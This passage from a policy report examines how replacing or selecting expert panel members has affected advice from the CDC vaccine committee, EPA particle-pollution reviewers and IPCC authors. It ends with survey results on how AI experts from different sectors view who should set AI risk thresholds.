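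## What happened when governments replaced a panel's members

The conflicting blood pressure thresholds came from separate institutions, which differed in more than their members. But when a government replaces the members of an existing panel, the panel keeps its legal task, and if little new research has appeared, the new members consider much the same evidence as the old ones. In recent years, the US government has replaced the members of two advisory committees, one on vaccines and one on air pollution.

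### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC makes the final decision, but several federal laws tie insurance coverage and a program of free vaccines for children to the committee's recommendations.

On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. His department added that the previous administration had appointed all 17, and that without the dismissals the new one could not have appointed a majority until 2028. This last reason concerned which administration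 would choose the committee, rather than any member's conduct.

The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) summarizes the three meetings at which the new members voted. In June 2025 they reaffirmed yearly flu vaccination for nearly everyone over six months old and recommended a new drug to protect infants from RSV, a respiratory virus. But they advised against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September they replaced the general recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with one that left the decision to patients and their doctors. They also recommended separate shots instead of a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox.

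In December 2025 the committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending that every baby get a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, the parents would instead decide with a doctor whether to give the dose. The committee still recommended it for babies whose mothers had tested positive.

The committee had long recommended the universal dose. The evidence had not changed as abruptly as the membership, so the new members are the most likely reason for the new advice. No single appointment decided the vote, because reversing it would have required three of the eight members in the majority to vote the other way. The flu vote shows that the new members did not reject everything their predecessors had supported.

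It is less clear that the replacement changed government policy. Kennedy announced in May 2025, before the dismissals, that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC shortened the list of vaccines it recommended for all children. It did not consult the committee on either change. The government might therefore have ended the universal hepatitis B dose even if the old members had stayed and objected.

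### The legal requirement of fair balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits how far a US official can shape a federal advisory committee's advice by choosing its members. The membership must be fairly balanced in points of view and in the functions the committee performs. The law also calls for safeguards against improper influence by whoever appoints the members.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued under this law, and on March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that the new vaccine committee probably violated it. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), which welcomed the ruling, he reasoned that only six of the committee's 15 members at the time appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Three had loosely related experience, and at least six appeared to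 have none.

The judge treated balance largely as a matter of expertise, reasoning that a committee without enough vaccine experts could not represent a fair range of views within the relevant scientific community. "Fairly balanced" could also mean that a committee should include people who disagree with one another, whatever their training. Kennedy came close to saying that the old committee failed this test when he called it a rubber stamp. The two readings can lead to very different panels when most specialists agree. A committee of experienced vaccine researchers may have few members who doubt the existing schedule, and adding doubters may mean appointing people with less experience.

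The judge also objected to how the department chose the members. Appointments had usually taken about two years, with outreach to professional organizations, letters of recommendation and a detailed review of each candidate. Kennedy named his first appointees two days after the dismissals, and the whole process seems to have taken less than four months. The department gave no reason for abandoning the usual procedure, so the judge found the change was probably arbitrary under a separate law on how agencies make decisions.

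The order suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and the CDC's January changes. Federal vaccine schedules mostly returned to their January 2025 versions, though the May 2025 change on COVID-19 vaccines stayed in force. Even recommendations that favored vaccination lost their effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that these included the committee's support for the new RSV drug, which left the drug's insurance coverage uncertain. The court has yet to decide the full case.

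In May 2026 the CDC published a new charter for the committee. The agency kept the number of voting members the same but widened the range of expertise they could bring to include, for example, statistics, health economics and recovery from serious vaccine injuries. It also told the committee to pay more attention to vaccine safety and to gaps in safety research. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026), the charter dropped the expectation of three meetings a year and added four outside groups as nonvoting participants, two of which the Center describes as main players in the anti-vaccine movement.

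The new charter could affect future disputes over the committee's balance, because courts judge balance partly by the work a committee does. A health economist who seemed unsuited to the committee under the old charter might qualify under the new one. An official who can rewrite a committee's task can therefore influence who counts as an expert for that committee.

The government appealed only the part of the ruling that blocked the 13 appointees. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, its lawyer argued that the order was stopping the committee from meeting, because a court might block any new appointees too. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some appeals judges also had concerns about the order. The chief judge said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. By then the committee had canceled two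 meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Two panels on fine-particle pollution

The air pollution case is a closer comparison because two groups advised on the same numerical limit at the same time. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit common pollutants enough to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". One limit covers fine particles, which are smaller than 2.5 micrometers across and can enter the lungs and bloodstream. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the limits every five years. The head of the EPA sets the limits but has to explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

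In October 2018, the EPA disbanded a larger panel of specialists that had helped its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) with reviews of particle pollution. The agency said it wanted to streamline the review, E&E News reported in *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help*. In *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019), former panel members complained that the EPA had dismissed them without notice, by press release.

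In April 2019 the seven official advisers asked the EPA to reappoint the panel, according to the House Science Committee Democrats (2020). They had also said in writing that they lacked expertise in key disciplines, according to a former EPA official quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019).

Exactly a year after the EPA disbanded the panel, 20 of its former members met on their own, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, fifteen worked at universities, one worked at a research institute, three had backgrounds in state air regulation, and one had retired from the electric power industry's research institute. They reviewed the EPA's drafts of its scientific assessment and policy analysis, which the official committee was also reviewing.

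The group unanimously called for stricter limits. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Experts Have Spoken*, the group recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 8–10, and the 24-hour limit from 35 to 25–30.

The official committee could not agree on the annual limit. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, summarized the two positions in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Some members wanted to keep the limit at 12 because they saw substantial uncertainty in the evidence linking fine particles to death and serious illness. Others wanted a lower limit because recent studies had found such links even in areas where the average was already below 12. Both groups had the same studies, so they seem to have disagreed largely about how strong the evidence had to be before the EPA acted. In December 2020 the EPA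 kept the limit at 12, for reasons close to those of the members who wanted no change.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of membership, but the independent group was also almost three times as large, covered more disciplines and consisted of people who chose to take part. At least 20 of the original 26 members did so, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, and those who felt strongly that the limit was too high may have been the most likely to attend. But even if every absent member had wanted to keep the limit at 12, about three quarters of the original panel would have favored a lower one.

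The original panel was not a neutral sample of experts either, since it dated from the Obama administration. Its members may also have wanted to show that the EPA was wrong to dismiss them. The difference in advice is strong evidence that the EPA would have heard different arguments if it had kept the panel, but it doesn't show what a randomly chosen group of air pollution researchers would have said.

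### The same committee after 2021

In 2021, under President Biden, the EPA dismissed the official committee's members and appointed a new group of seven. The new committee unanimously advised lowering the annual limit.

| Group | Advice on the annual limit (micrograms per cubic meter) | Evidence considered |
|---|---|---|
| Independent panel, 2019 | 8 to 10 | EPA drafts from 2018 and 2019 |
| Official committee, 2019 | No agreement: some members would keep 12, others would lower it | EPA drafts from 2018 and 2019 |
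| Official committee after reappointment, 2022 | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 | Earlier assessment plus newer studies |

The reappointed committee had more evidence than its predecessor because the EPA had added recent studies to its scientific assessment. The EPA said these studies justified reopening the question, but the NR3 Coalition, an industry group, argued that the scientific record was "substantively similar" to the one behind the 2020 decision. Each had an interest in its answer, since the industry wanted to keep the old limit and the EPA had to justify changing it. If the industry was right about the evidence, the change in membership accounts for more of the change in advice.

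The independent panel had recommended 8 to 10 in 2019 without the newer studies, so experts like its members did not need those studies to reach the range that the new committee's majority later chose. However, Elizabeth Sheppard, who chaired the new committee, and Judith Chow, one of its members, had both been on the independent panel. The Environmental Protection Network (2022), a group of former EPA staff, praised the mix of former and new panelists in the review. Because of this overlap, the matching ranges are weaker confirmation than two unconnected groups would have provided.

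Changing the committee's members had changed its advice on both limits. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit to 9, the middle of the range the majority had recommended. It left the 24-hour limit at 35, although most of the committee had wanted that lowered too.

The 2024 limit remains in force, despite the current administration's attempt to remove it. Industry groups and several states had challenged it in court, and in November 2025 the EPA stopped defending it and asked the court to strike it down. The agency argued that it had exceeded its legal authority and should have considered costs. The D.C. Circuit rejected these arguments in June 2026 and upheld the limit. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* notes that the ruling stopped the government from dropping the limit without following the normal process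 for changing a rule.

In July 2026 another federal court ordered the EPA to identify, by February 6, 2027, the areas that violate the limit (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). The EPA had already missed its legal deadline for doing so (Silva, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*, 2026).

### Steering a verdict and ordinary variation

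These cases show what the same institution advised before and after a known change in membership, which comparisons of guideline authors with and without industry ties do not. If the advice changes soon after the membership does, while the evidence barely changes, differences between institutions or topics cannot be the reason. The particle case is especially useful because the membership changed again in 2021, when an administration that favored tighter pollution limits appointed the new members, and the advice then became stricter.

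But a new government also appoints new agency heads, who choose what staff work on and which questions to reopen. An agency's position can therefore change with the administration even when the panel's advice has not. The EPA's reversal in November 2025, for example, rested on legal arguments and costs, not on new advice from the committee. This makes the before-and-after comparison stronger evidence that new members changed a panel's advice than that they changed the final rule.

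The greater weakness of this evidence is that officials can choose members whose views they already know. Kennedy's appointees included vocal vaccine skeptics. If an official appoints people because they seem likely to vote a certain way, and they do, the result mostly shows that the official predicted their votes correctly. We can learn little from it about how much a panel's advice would vary if professional societies nominated the members and nobody checked their opinions first.

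Deliberate selection can reverse a panel's verdict even on a question where ordinary variation in membership would hardly ever do so. If 20 percent of qualified experts would vote to end the universal hepatitis B dose, a panel of 11 drawn at random from all qualified experts would have a majority for ending it only about 1 percent of the time. If 40 percent would vote that way, the figure rises to about 25 percent. An official who knows the candidates' views can get the same majority every time by finding six people who agree, however rare their opinion is.

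These two cases also attracted attention because the replacements were abrupt and the advice changed. Governments may have replaced members of other panels without any noticeable effect, and those cases are much less likely to reach the courts or the news. Ordinary turnover would better show how much a panel's advice usually varies with its membership. Researchers could follow a committee as members' terms expire and they are replaced through the usual nominations, and check whether its advice on recurring questions changes.

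## Who writes climate assessments and what the text says

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a model for some newer AI bodies, comes closer to ordinary turnover. It appoints authors for each major assessment through its usual nominations, and just over half of the sixth assessment's authors were new to the process. But the assessments come five to seven years apart, so the evidence changes along with the authors. Researchers have therefore studied, within single assessments, who the authors are, whose work they cite and whose comments they accept.

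### How the IPCC chooses its authors

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Its authors work in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways to limit it). Each group writes a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments approve the summary line by line.

Governments nominate IPCC authors, but the IPCC's Bureau chooses them. According to Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, scientists apply to an official contact in their country, often in the environment ministry, or someone else puts them forward. The official then sends a selection of names to the IPCC. Observer organizations can also nominate people. The Bureau, which consists of the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and working group co-chairs, looks mainly for expertise,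 but it also tries to balance scientific views, regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans.

The figures below come from IPCC (2025), except the number of nominees for the sixth assessment, which comes from *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026).

| | Sixth assessment (2021–2023) | Seventh assessment (due by late 2029) |
|---|---|---|
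| Nominees | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Experts appointed | 721 | 664 |
| Share of nominees appointed | 25% | 18% |
| From developing countries or economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

A panel can look more international when its authors are counted by citizenship than by where they work. Half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42 percent work there. Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain.

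The two-stage process limits one government's influence over who writes the assessment. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the United States from an IPCC planning meeting and reportedly told federal scientists to stop work on the assessment. The new list has only one author from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US weather and ocean agency, down from eight for the sixth assessment. But 55 authors on the list work in the United States, more than in any other country except the United Kingdom. A government can still influence the pool of candidates, because the Bureau cannot appoint people whom nobody nominates.

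### The authors of the 2014 mitigation report

In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) traced the careers of 273 authors of the 2014 report on mitigation. Many, including many from other regions, had trained at US or British institutions. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, while scholars from the humanities hardly took part. A few authors often wrote papers together and connected much of the rest of the team. Corbera and colleagues suggested that recruiting from more countries may add fewer new viewpoints than people expect, because so many authors have similar training.

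Two members of that team, Hughes and Paterson, then looked at whose research the report cited. In *Narrowing the climate field* (2017), they identified 44 authors who were among the 20 best connected or had more than 15 papers cited in the report. Of these, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Only 32 percent had never worked on an IPCC report before, compared with 73 percent of all authors by the IPCC's figures.

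Thirty-eight people, about 14 percent of the team, received 53 percent of the report's citations to its own authors. Another 71 authors had no work cited apart from earlier IPCC reports. This was true of 49 percent of authors from the global south and 12 percent of those from the north. Some southern authors may have published less, or in languages other than English.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an Austrian research institute known for modeling future energy use and emissions, was especially prominent. Ten of the 44 had worked there, and 34 had either worked there or written a paper with someone who had. The same was true of 36 percent of the whole team and 53 percent of the people who wrote the Summary for Policymakers.

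Authors also produced research for the assessment they were writing. At the authors' first meeting, the organizers invited them to look for gaps in the literature and consider how to fill them before the deadline for new papers. Nearly all 17 authors on the farming and forests chapter wrote an article together, which the report then cited. For four of them, it was their only citation. Authors can therefore end up judging their own work, much as surgeons do when they rate surgery.

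Hughes and Paterson also surveyed the authors and heard from 62 of the 275 people they contacted. One author from the global south recalled that the most eminent authors "mainly talked among themselves", and another described feeling alone.

Hughes and Paterson conclude that the report probably gave a limited picture of research on mitigation. But both studies document who the authors were and only infer that this influenced the content, without comparing the text with what another team would have written. The 44 were also bound to account for many citations, since Hughes and Paterson chose most of them for being highly cited. In most fields a few researchers receive a large share of all citations, so the leading modelers of emissions would probably be cited often in any report on the subject. Comparing the report's citations with those in independent reviews of the same topics would be a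 better test.

### Comments from an author's own country

Crippa and Bayer came closer to measuring an effect on the text. Before governments approved the summary of the 2022 mitigation report, they sent its authors 4,954 comments on a draft of about 40 pages. Research assistants compared the draft with the revised version and recorded whether the authors had incorporated each comment and whether they had deleted anything in response. Any change that addressed a comment, however small, counted as incorporating it.

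Crippa and Bayer left out purely editorial comments, comments from the European Union, and comments that made several points or concerned several passages. This left 3,646 comments. Each passage of the summary cites the chapters it is based on, so the researchers could identify which authors were responsible for it and where they worked.

In one comment, the United States asked why solar panels supplied a smaller share of the world's electricity than onshore wind turbines, although both had about the same capacity. The figure it asked about drew on two chapters with 24 authors, three of whom worked at US universities and one at a US national laboratory. The authors added an explanation that the same capacity of wind power produces about twice as much electricity as solar.

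Authors incorporated 31 percent of all comments and deleted text in response to 8 percent. Countries with many authors tended to have a higher share of their comments incorporated. The United States and Germany, for example, each had 37 percent incorporated. Belgium and St. Lucia also had high shares, despite having few or no authors.

These raw figures could be misleading because countries with many climate scientists may send better comments. Crippa and Bayer therefore compared comments on the same passage and adjusted for each country's overall success rate. Their estimates show whether a government's comments succeeded more often than usual on passages where an unusually large share of the authors worked in its country.

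| Authors counted | Change in the chance of incorporation for each extra percentage point of authors from the commenting country | Change in the chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| University staff | +0.7 points | +0.2 points (weak evidence) |
| University and research institute staff | +0.5 points | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Everyone else | +0.5 points (not significant) | 0 (not significant) |

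A government's comment had a predicted 63 percent chance of being incorporated when about a third of the authors responsible for the passage were academics from its country, compared with 43 percent when none were. For a passage on energy demand, 12 percent of the authors worked at British universities, which by this estimate raised the British government's chance of having a comment incorporated by about 9 percentage points.

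The result for incorporation held up under several checks and did not depend on any one country or passage. Authors were no more likely to accept editorial corrections from their own country, which suggests that the pattern concerns the substance of the text. Governments also did not comment more often on passages that their own country's academics had worked on. The evidence on deletions is much weaker and disappeared under a different statistical model.

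The main difficulty is that countries have expertise in particular subjects. If Norway had unusually good researchers on carbon storage, the IPCC would probably appoint Norwegians to that chapter, and Norway's government could get good advice on its comments, perhaps from the appointees' colleagues. Those comments might succeed because they were right. Controlling for Norway's average success rate would not remove this advantage, because it applies only to carbon storage. Crippa and Bayer also controlled for the length, readability and technicality of comments, but none of these measures whether a comment is correct.

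### Why authors might favor their own government

Crippa and Bayer argue that academics support their government's comments because doing so can help them get the prestigious appointments, recognition and research money they want. They do not think governments put pressure on authors. If governments did, authors who work for them should favor their own country most, but the researchers found no significant effect outside universities and research institutes.

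The null result for authors outside research is weak evidence against pressure. This group combines ministry staff, who were 5 percent of all authors, with people from companies and international organizations. Its estimate of 0.5 points equals the estimate for researchers but is less precise. The plausible range, roughly −0.1 to 1.1, includes the 0.7 found for university staff, so government employees may have favored their own country as much as academics did.

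To study the motives directly, Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 people who wrote the fifth and sixth assessments to take a survey, and 225 replied. Two thirds said that IPCC reports influence national research strategies and funding. About a quarter had become authors partly to build a record for later academic or political appointments. Almost half had faced a conflict between the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. These answers make the career explanation plausible, but they don't show that anyone accepted a weak comment to gain recognition.

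The survey also contained an experiment, which 167 of the authors completed. Each saw six draft statements, each with a government comment, all invented for the experiment. One comment proposed calling human influence the "primary driver" of warming instead of the "dominant driver". The researchers randomly varied whether a comment seemed to come from the author's own country or another, then asked whether the author would change the text.

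Authors accepted about 54 percent of comments from other countries and 48 percent from their own. Crippa and Bayer had predicted the opposite, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among authors who were not researchers, acceptance was nearly 20 percentage points lower for comments from their own country, but there were only 19 such authors.

Crippa and Bayer offer an explanation that they admit they devised after seeing the results. Real authors can check a comment against the full report and use the report to justify accepting it, while participants in the experiment had only one sentence to go on. Real authors also decide as a team, so nobody can tell who favored whom. Participants decided alone and may have wanted to avoid looking partisan, and those who worked for ministries may have overcorrected. This is possible, but the survey's anonymity should have reduced any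 worry about appearances.

Real comments may also have succeeded because governments were well informed about their own scientists' subjects and wrote better comments on them. The experiment assigned countries at random, which removed any link between a comment's source and its quality. If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish in the experiment, and it did. Crippa and Bayer say they would have needed about 400 authors to detect a difference as small as the one they observed. But the regression implies that having a third of the author team from the commenting country adds 20 points. A lone author from that country should show at least as large an effect, and the experiment gives no sign of one.

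Taken together, the two results indicate that governments probably have more success with their comments when their own scientists are writing the text, but it is unclear whether favoritism is the reason. The research assistants did not record whether the accepted comments made the summary more or less alarming, so the study cannot show that a different mix of countries would have made it stricter.

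### Where authors place the lines between levels of risk

The closest climate parallel to an AI threshold is a set of diagrams called "burning embers". In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not say how much warming would be dangerous. Since 2001, IPCC authors have drawn colored columns that show how different risks grow with temperature. White now means no detectable harm from climate change, yellow means moderate risk, red high risk and purple very high risk. The original columns covered five broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and threatened ecosystems, and later reports added columns for particular regions and systems.

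Nobody has to act when warming reaches the point where one color turns into the next, so that point is not a threshold in the full sense. Governments decide separately when to act, as they did when they agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C. But the authors have to judge where one category ends on a continuous scale, which resembles deciding when an AI model's capabilities become "high" risk.

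Climate assessment authors have tried to leave some value judgments to others. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, describes seven criteria that the fourth assessment listed for judging a risk, including its size, its timing and whether the damage could be reversed. The authors left the seventh, the importance of the threatened system, to policymakers. Defining the risk categories still requires value judgments. For a 2019 report on land, the authors agreed that a risk could be moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares, but someone else might rate harm to 900,000 people as high.

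In the early assessments, authors settled the transitions in meetings and did not systematically document how. The 2019 land report used a more formal procedure. Eight authors from different chapters, regions and disciplines drew on a shared database of evidence from more than 300 articles. Each privately estimated the lowest, highest and most likely temperature for every transition and gave reasons. They could revise their estimates after seeing everyone's anonymous answers. A facilitator then led a discussion of each transition until they agreed.

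This is close to the RAND/UCLA method, except that the process ends in consensus instead of another private rating. A risk can be very high only if people's ability to adapt is limited, and the authors' estimates moved closer together once they had discussed and agreed on what counted as a limit. They also had to choose between a narrow range of temperatures, which is more useful to governments, and a wide one in which they could have more confidence.

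### Whether new authors moved the lines

The temperatures assigned to the risk transitions have changed a lot since 2001. Between the third and fourth assessments, the average midpoint of the transition from moderate to high risk fell from 2.85°C to 1.5°C. Only two of the 19 authors who made the fourth assessment's judgments had worked on the equivalent chapter of the third. On their own, these facts might suggest that the new authors were more cautious.

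But they also had new research. Zommers and colleagues, many of whom have been IPCC authors, attribute most of the changes to advances in science. The clearest example is the risk of abrupt events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The third assessment put the start of high risk at about 5.5°C, while a 2018 report put it below 2°C. Between the two reports, researchers found evidence that ice sheets shrank substantially in an earlier warm period, when the world was at most 2°C warmer than before industrialization.

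Changes in definitions mattered too. The fifth assessment put some risks from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures than the fourth had. One likely reason is that the fifth began to require evidence that climate change had caused the harm before rating a risk as moderate. The third assessment used broad temperature bands, so small differences between it and later assessments mean little.

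Other transitions, including those for threatened ecosystems, hardly moved. That gives some reason to doubt that each new group of authors imposed its own level of caution, though a change in membership could affect only some judgments.

Zommers and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of the causes would take more analysis. The records may be too incomplete for one. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, put every burning ember since 2001 into a single database. They could recover all the temperatures, but IPCC authors had not always recorded their reasons for choosing them. Some transitions for the five reasons for concern moved by about 1°C between the fifth and sixth assessments, and the IPCC attributed this to new evidence.

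The history of the diagrams neither shows nor rules out that the choice of authors affected where the lines were drawn. The eight authors' private first estimates from the land report could provide some evidence. If those estimates were far apart for a transition, its final position probably depended more on who the authors were.

### The dispute over the chapter on extreme weather

In August 2025 a dispute began over who was chosen to write the chapter on regional climate and extreme events in the IPCC's seventh assessment. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *A Takeover of the IPCC* (Pielke 2025) that nine of the chapter's 20 authors, and two of its three coordinators, specialize in extreme event attribution.

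Event attribution research estimates how much climate change altered a particular storm, flood or heat wave. Dessler (2026) reports in *The Merchants of Doubt are coming for Extreme Event Attribution science* that several groups have calculated that climate change increased Hurricane Harvey's rainfall over Houston by 15 to 38 percent. An older approach is to look for changes in the weather over decades and then investigate their causes. Pielke considers the older approach more rigorous and says the IPCC has used it to reach cautious conclusions about most kinds of extreme weather. He regards event attribution as a tool for publicity and for lawsuits against oil companies, and expects the new authors to give it more weight.

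Pielke's main target was Friederike Otto, one of the coordinating authors and a co-founder of World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes rapid studies of extreme events. He quoted her remark that the role brings "a lot of opportunity to shape the structure and focus of the chapter". An advocacy arm of the US oil industry took up his criticism.

Otto and others replied in *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author for linking disasters to global* (Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey, 2025). Otto said that Pielke had taken her comments about litigation out of context, that her group's methods had passed peer review, and that its studies sometimes find no influence from climate change. Jakob Zscheischler, another of the chapter's authors, had no concerns about her appointment. He and the climate scientist Andrew Dessler pointed out that other authors and several rounds of outside review limit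 any one person's influence. The IPCC said that its selection process, reviews and conflict-of-interest policy protect the balance of its reports. Clark and colleagues report that most climate scientists see event attribution as a complement to the older approach.

The point about individual authors is a better reply to the attack on Otto than to the count, because nine specialists who share a view of their field could influence a chapter even if none of them could alone. Reviewers can object, but the authors decide how to respond. However, Otto also worked on the sixth assessment, which Pielke praises for its coolness toward event attribution.

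Pielke's count is rough, because he produced it with Google Scholar and ChatGPT and it combines a count of people who study individual events with a judgment about what they will conclude. He says these specialists are far more common on the chapter than in the field, but he gives no figure for the field. Governments had also agreed on an outline that includes the causes of changes in extremes, so the Bureau had good reason to appoint people who study causes.

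Dessler argues that critics are attacking the authors because the chapter does not exist yet, and that they have shown no actual bias. In a November follow-up, *Missing the boat on extreme event attribution* (Dessler, 2026), he adds that almost none of the attacks engage with the science. Pielke's article does so at one point, contrasting World Weather Attribution's finding that the heaviest monsoon rain in part of Pakistan had become about 22 percent more intense with a peer-reviewed study that projected no clear increase from further emissions. Pielke calls such claims impossible to reconcile, though the finding is about past change and the projection is about the future. The chapter's authors will have to weigh studies like these, and specialists in event attribution may well trust the first kind more.

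The IPCC expects its working group reports to start appearing in mid-2028. If the chapter then relies more on event attribution, the reason may be the field's rapid growth, which will give the chapter more studies to assess, rather than the choice of authors. The US National Academies of Sciences is reviewing the same literature, which will provide a useful comparison. But Pielke says that at least five of the chapter's 20 authors have taken part in that review in some way, so it would not be fully independent.

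## How groups of AI experts differ on risk and thresholds

Researchers have surveyed individual AI experts and compared their answers by employer, field or forecasting record. Nobody appears to have given two differently chosen panels of experts the same evidence and asked each to set a threshold.

### Who should set thresholds

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to rate 98 statements about AI thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 268 belonged to a network of policy experts that advises the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the other 111 were AI researchers outside the network. In all, 166 people took part and 116 finished.

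Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (an average of −1.43) and letting companies set them for now and governments take over later (−1.03). They were mildly against governments setting them alone (−0.42) and neutral about governments and companies setting them together (−0.03). The only option they supported was a panel that also included academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08). The survey had no question about how many seats each group should have.

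Private-sector respondents probably also rejected the idea, so their small share of the sample (21.6 percent) is unlikely to explain the verdict against companies. Schuett and colleagues list the five statements on which the private sector differed most clearly from everyone else, and this statement is not among them.

### What a different mix of sectors would change

The clearest differences are about what thresholds should do and what companies should do about them. The last two columns below show what the average would be for groups with different shares of private-sector members, if each sector's views stayed the same.

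| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else | Average if 21.6% are private-sector | Average if 80% are private-sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute thresholds should identify AI systems that need further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | −0.417 | 0.515 | 0.31 | −0.23 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
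| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| The limitations of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.667 | 1.455 | 1.28 | 0.82 |

For the first statement, if *w* is the private sector's share of the group, the average is:

−0.167*w* + 0.788(1 − *w*)

With the survey's mix of experts, the group moderately supports using training compute to decide which models need a closer look, as the EU's AI Act does. With 80 percent from the private sector, the group is neutral. The average would turn negative only if the private-sector share rose above about 83 percent. No mix would make the average negative on notifying a public body, because both groups favor it.

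Changing a panel's members could therefore affect whether it wants a compute threshold at all. The survey had no question about how high a threshold should be, so it cannot show whether a panel dominated by companies would choose a higher number. Respondents also answered alone, whereas members of a panel might persuade one another.

The direction of the differences fits the finding from medicine that people are more critical of performance criteria they will have to meet themselves. Companies would bear the cost of extra scrutiny and notification. But people in business may also know more about what these duties involve, and the private-sector category was not limited to companies that develop AI.

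About 25 of the people who finished the survey worked in the private sector, but the comparison with other respondents may include fewer of them. Every private-sector average in the table is a multiple of one twelfth, and every average for the others is a multiple of one thirty-third, which suggests that Schuett and colleagues compared only 12 people with 33. That would also help explain why the average they report for all respondents on the first statement is 0.68 rather than 0.58. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the average by a third of a point.

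Even if the sectors held identical views, about five of the 98 statements would show a difference on the usual test by chance. The five gaps in the table are more convincing because each is at least three times its standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance. For the first statement, this depends on correcting an apparent misprint. The survey gives the difference as −0.955 but its confidence interval as −0.148 to −0.43, which does not contain it. The interval's first number was probably meant to be −1.48.

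### Support for thresholds set by outsiders

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) asked experts about a stricter arrangement. A third party, such as a regulator or standards body, would set the thresholds, and companies would have to be ready to halt development and deployment as soon as a model crossed one. Between 51 and 78 percent of respondents, depending on the type of harm, agreed this would effectively reduce risk, and 97 percent thought it technically feasible.

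Of the 303 experts invited to take the survey, 76 completed it, and only six of those worked in industry. About 12 percent of the invited industry experts responded, compared with 27 percent of academics and 29 percent of people at nonprofits. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and the team found some of the experts through its own professional networks.

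The small number of industry respondents matters more for some of these results than for others. Suppose all six industry respondents opposed thresholds set by a third party. If industry had made up 17.2 percent of respondents, matching its share of those invited, and all of them had been opposed, the highest level of agreement would have fallen from 78 to about 70 percent. The lowest would have fallen from 51 to about 46 percent, losing its majority.

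Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Uuk and colleagues caution that respondents who called a measure effective under these conditions did not necessarily want governments to adopt it. A respondent who doubts that regulators are competent, for example, could call third-party thresholds effective and still oppose them.

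### Safety researchers and other AI experts

An expert's specialty within AI may matter more than whether they work at a university or a company. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
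|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

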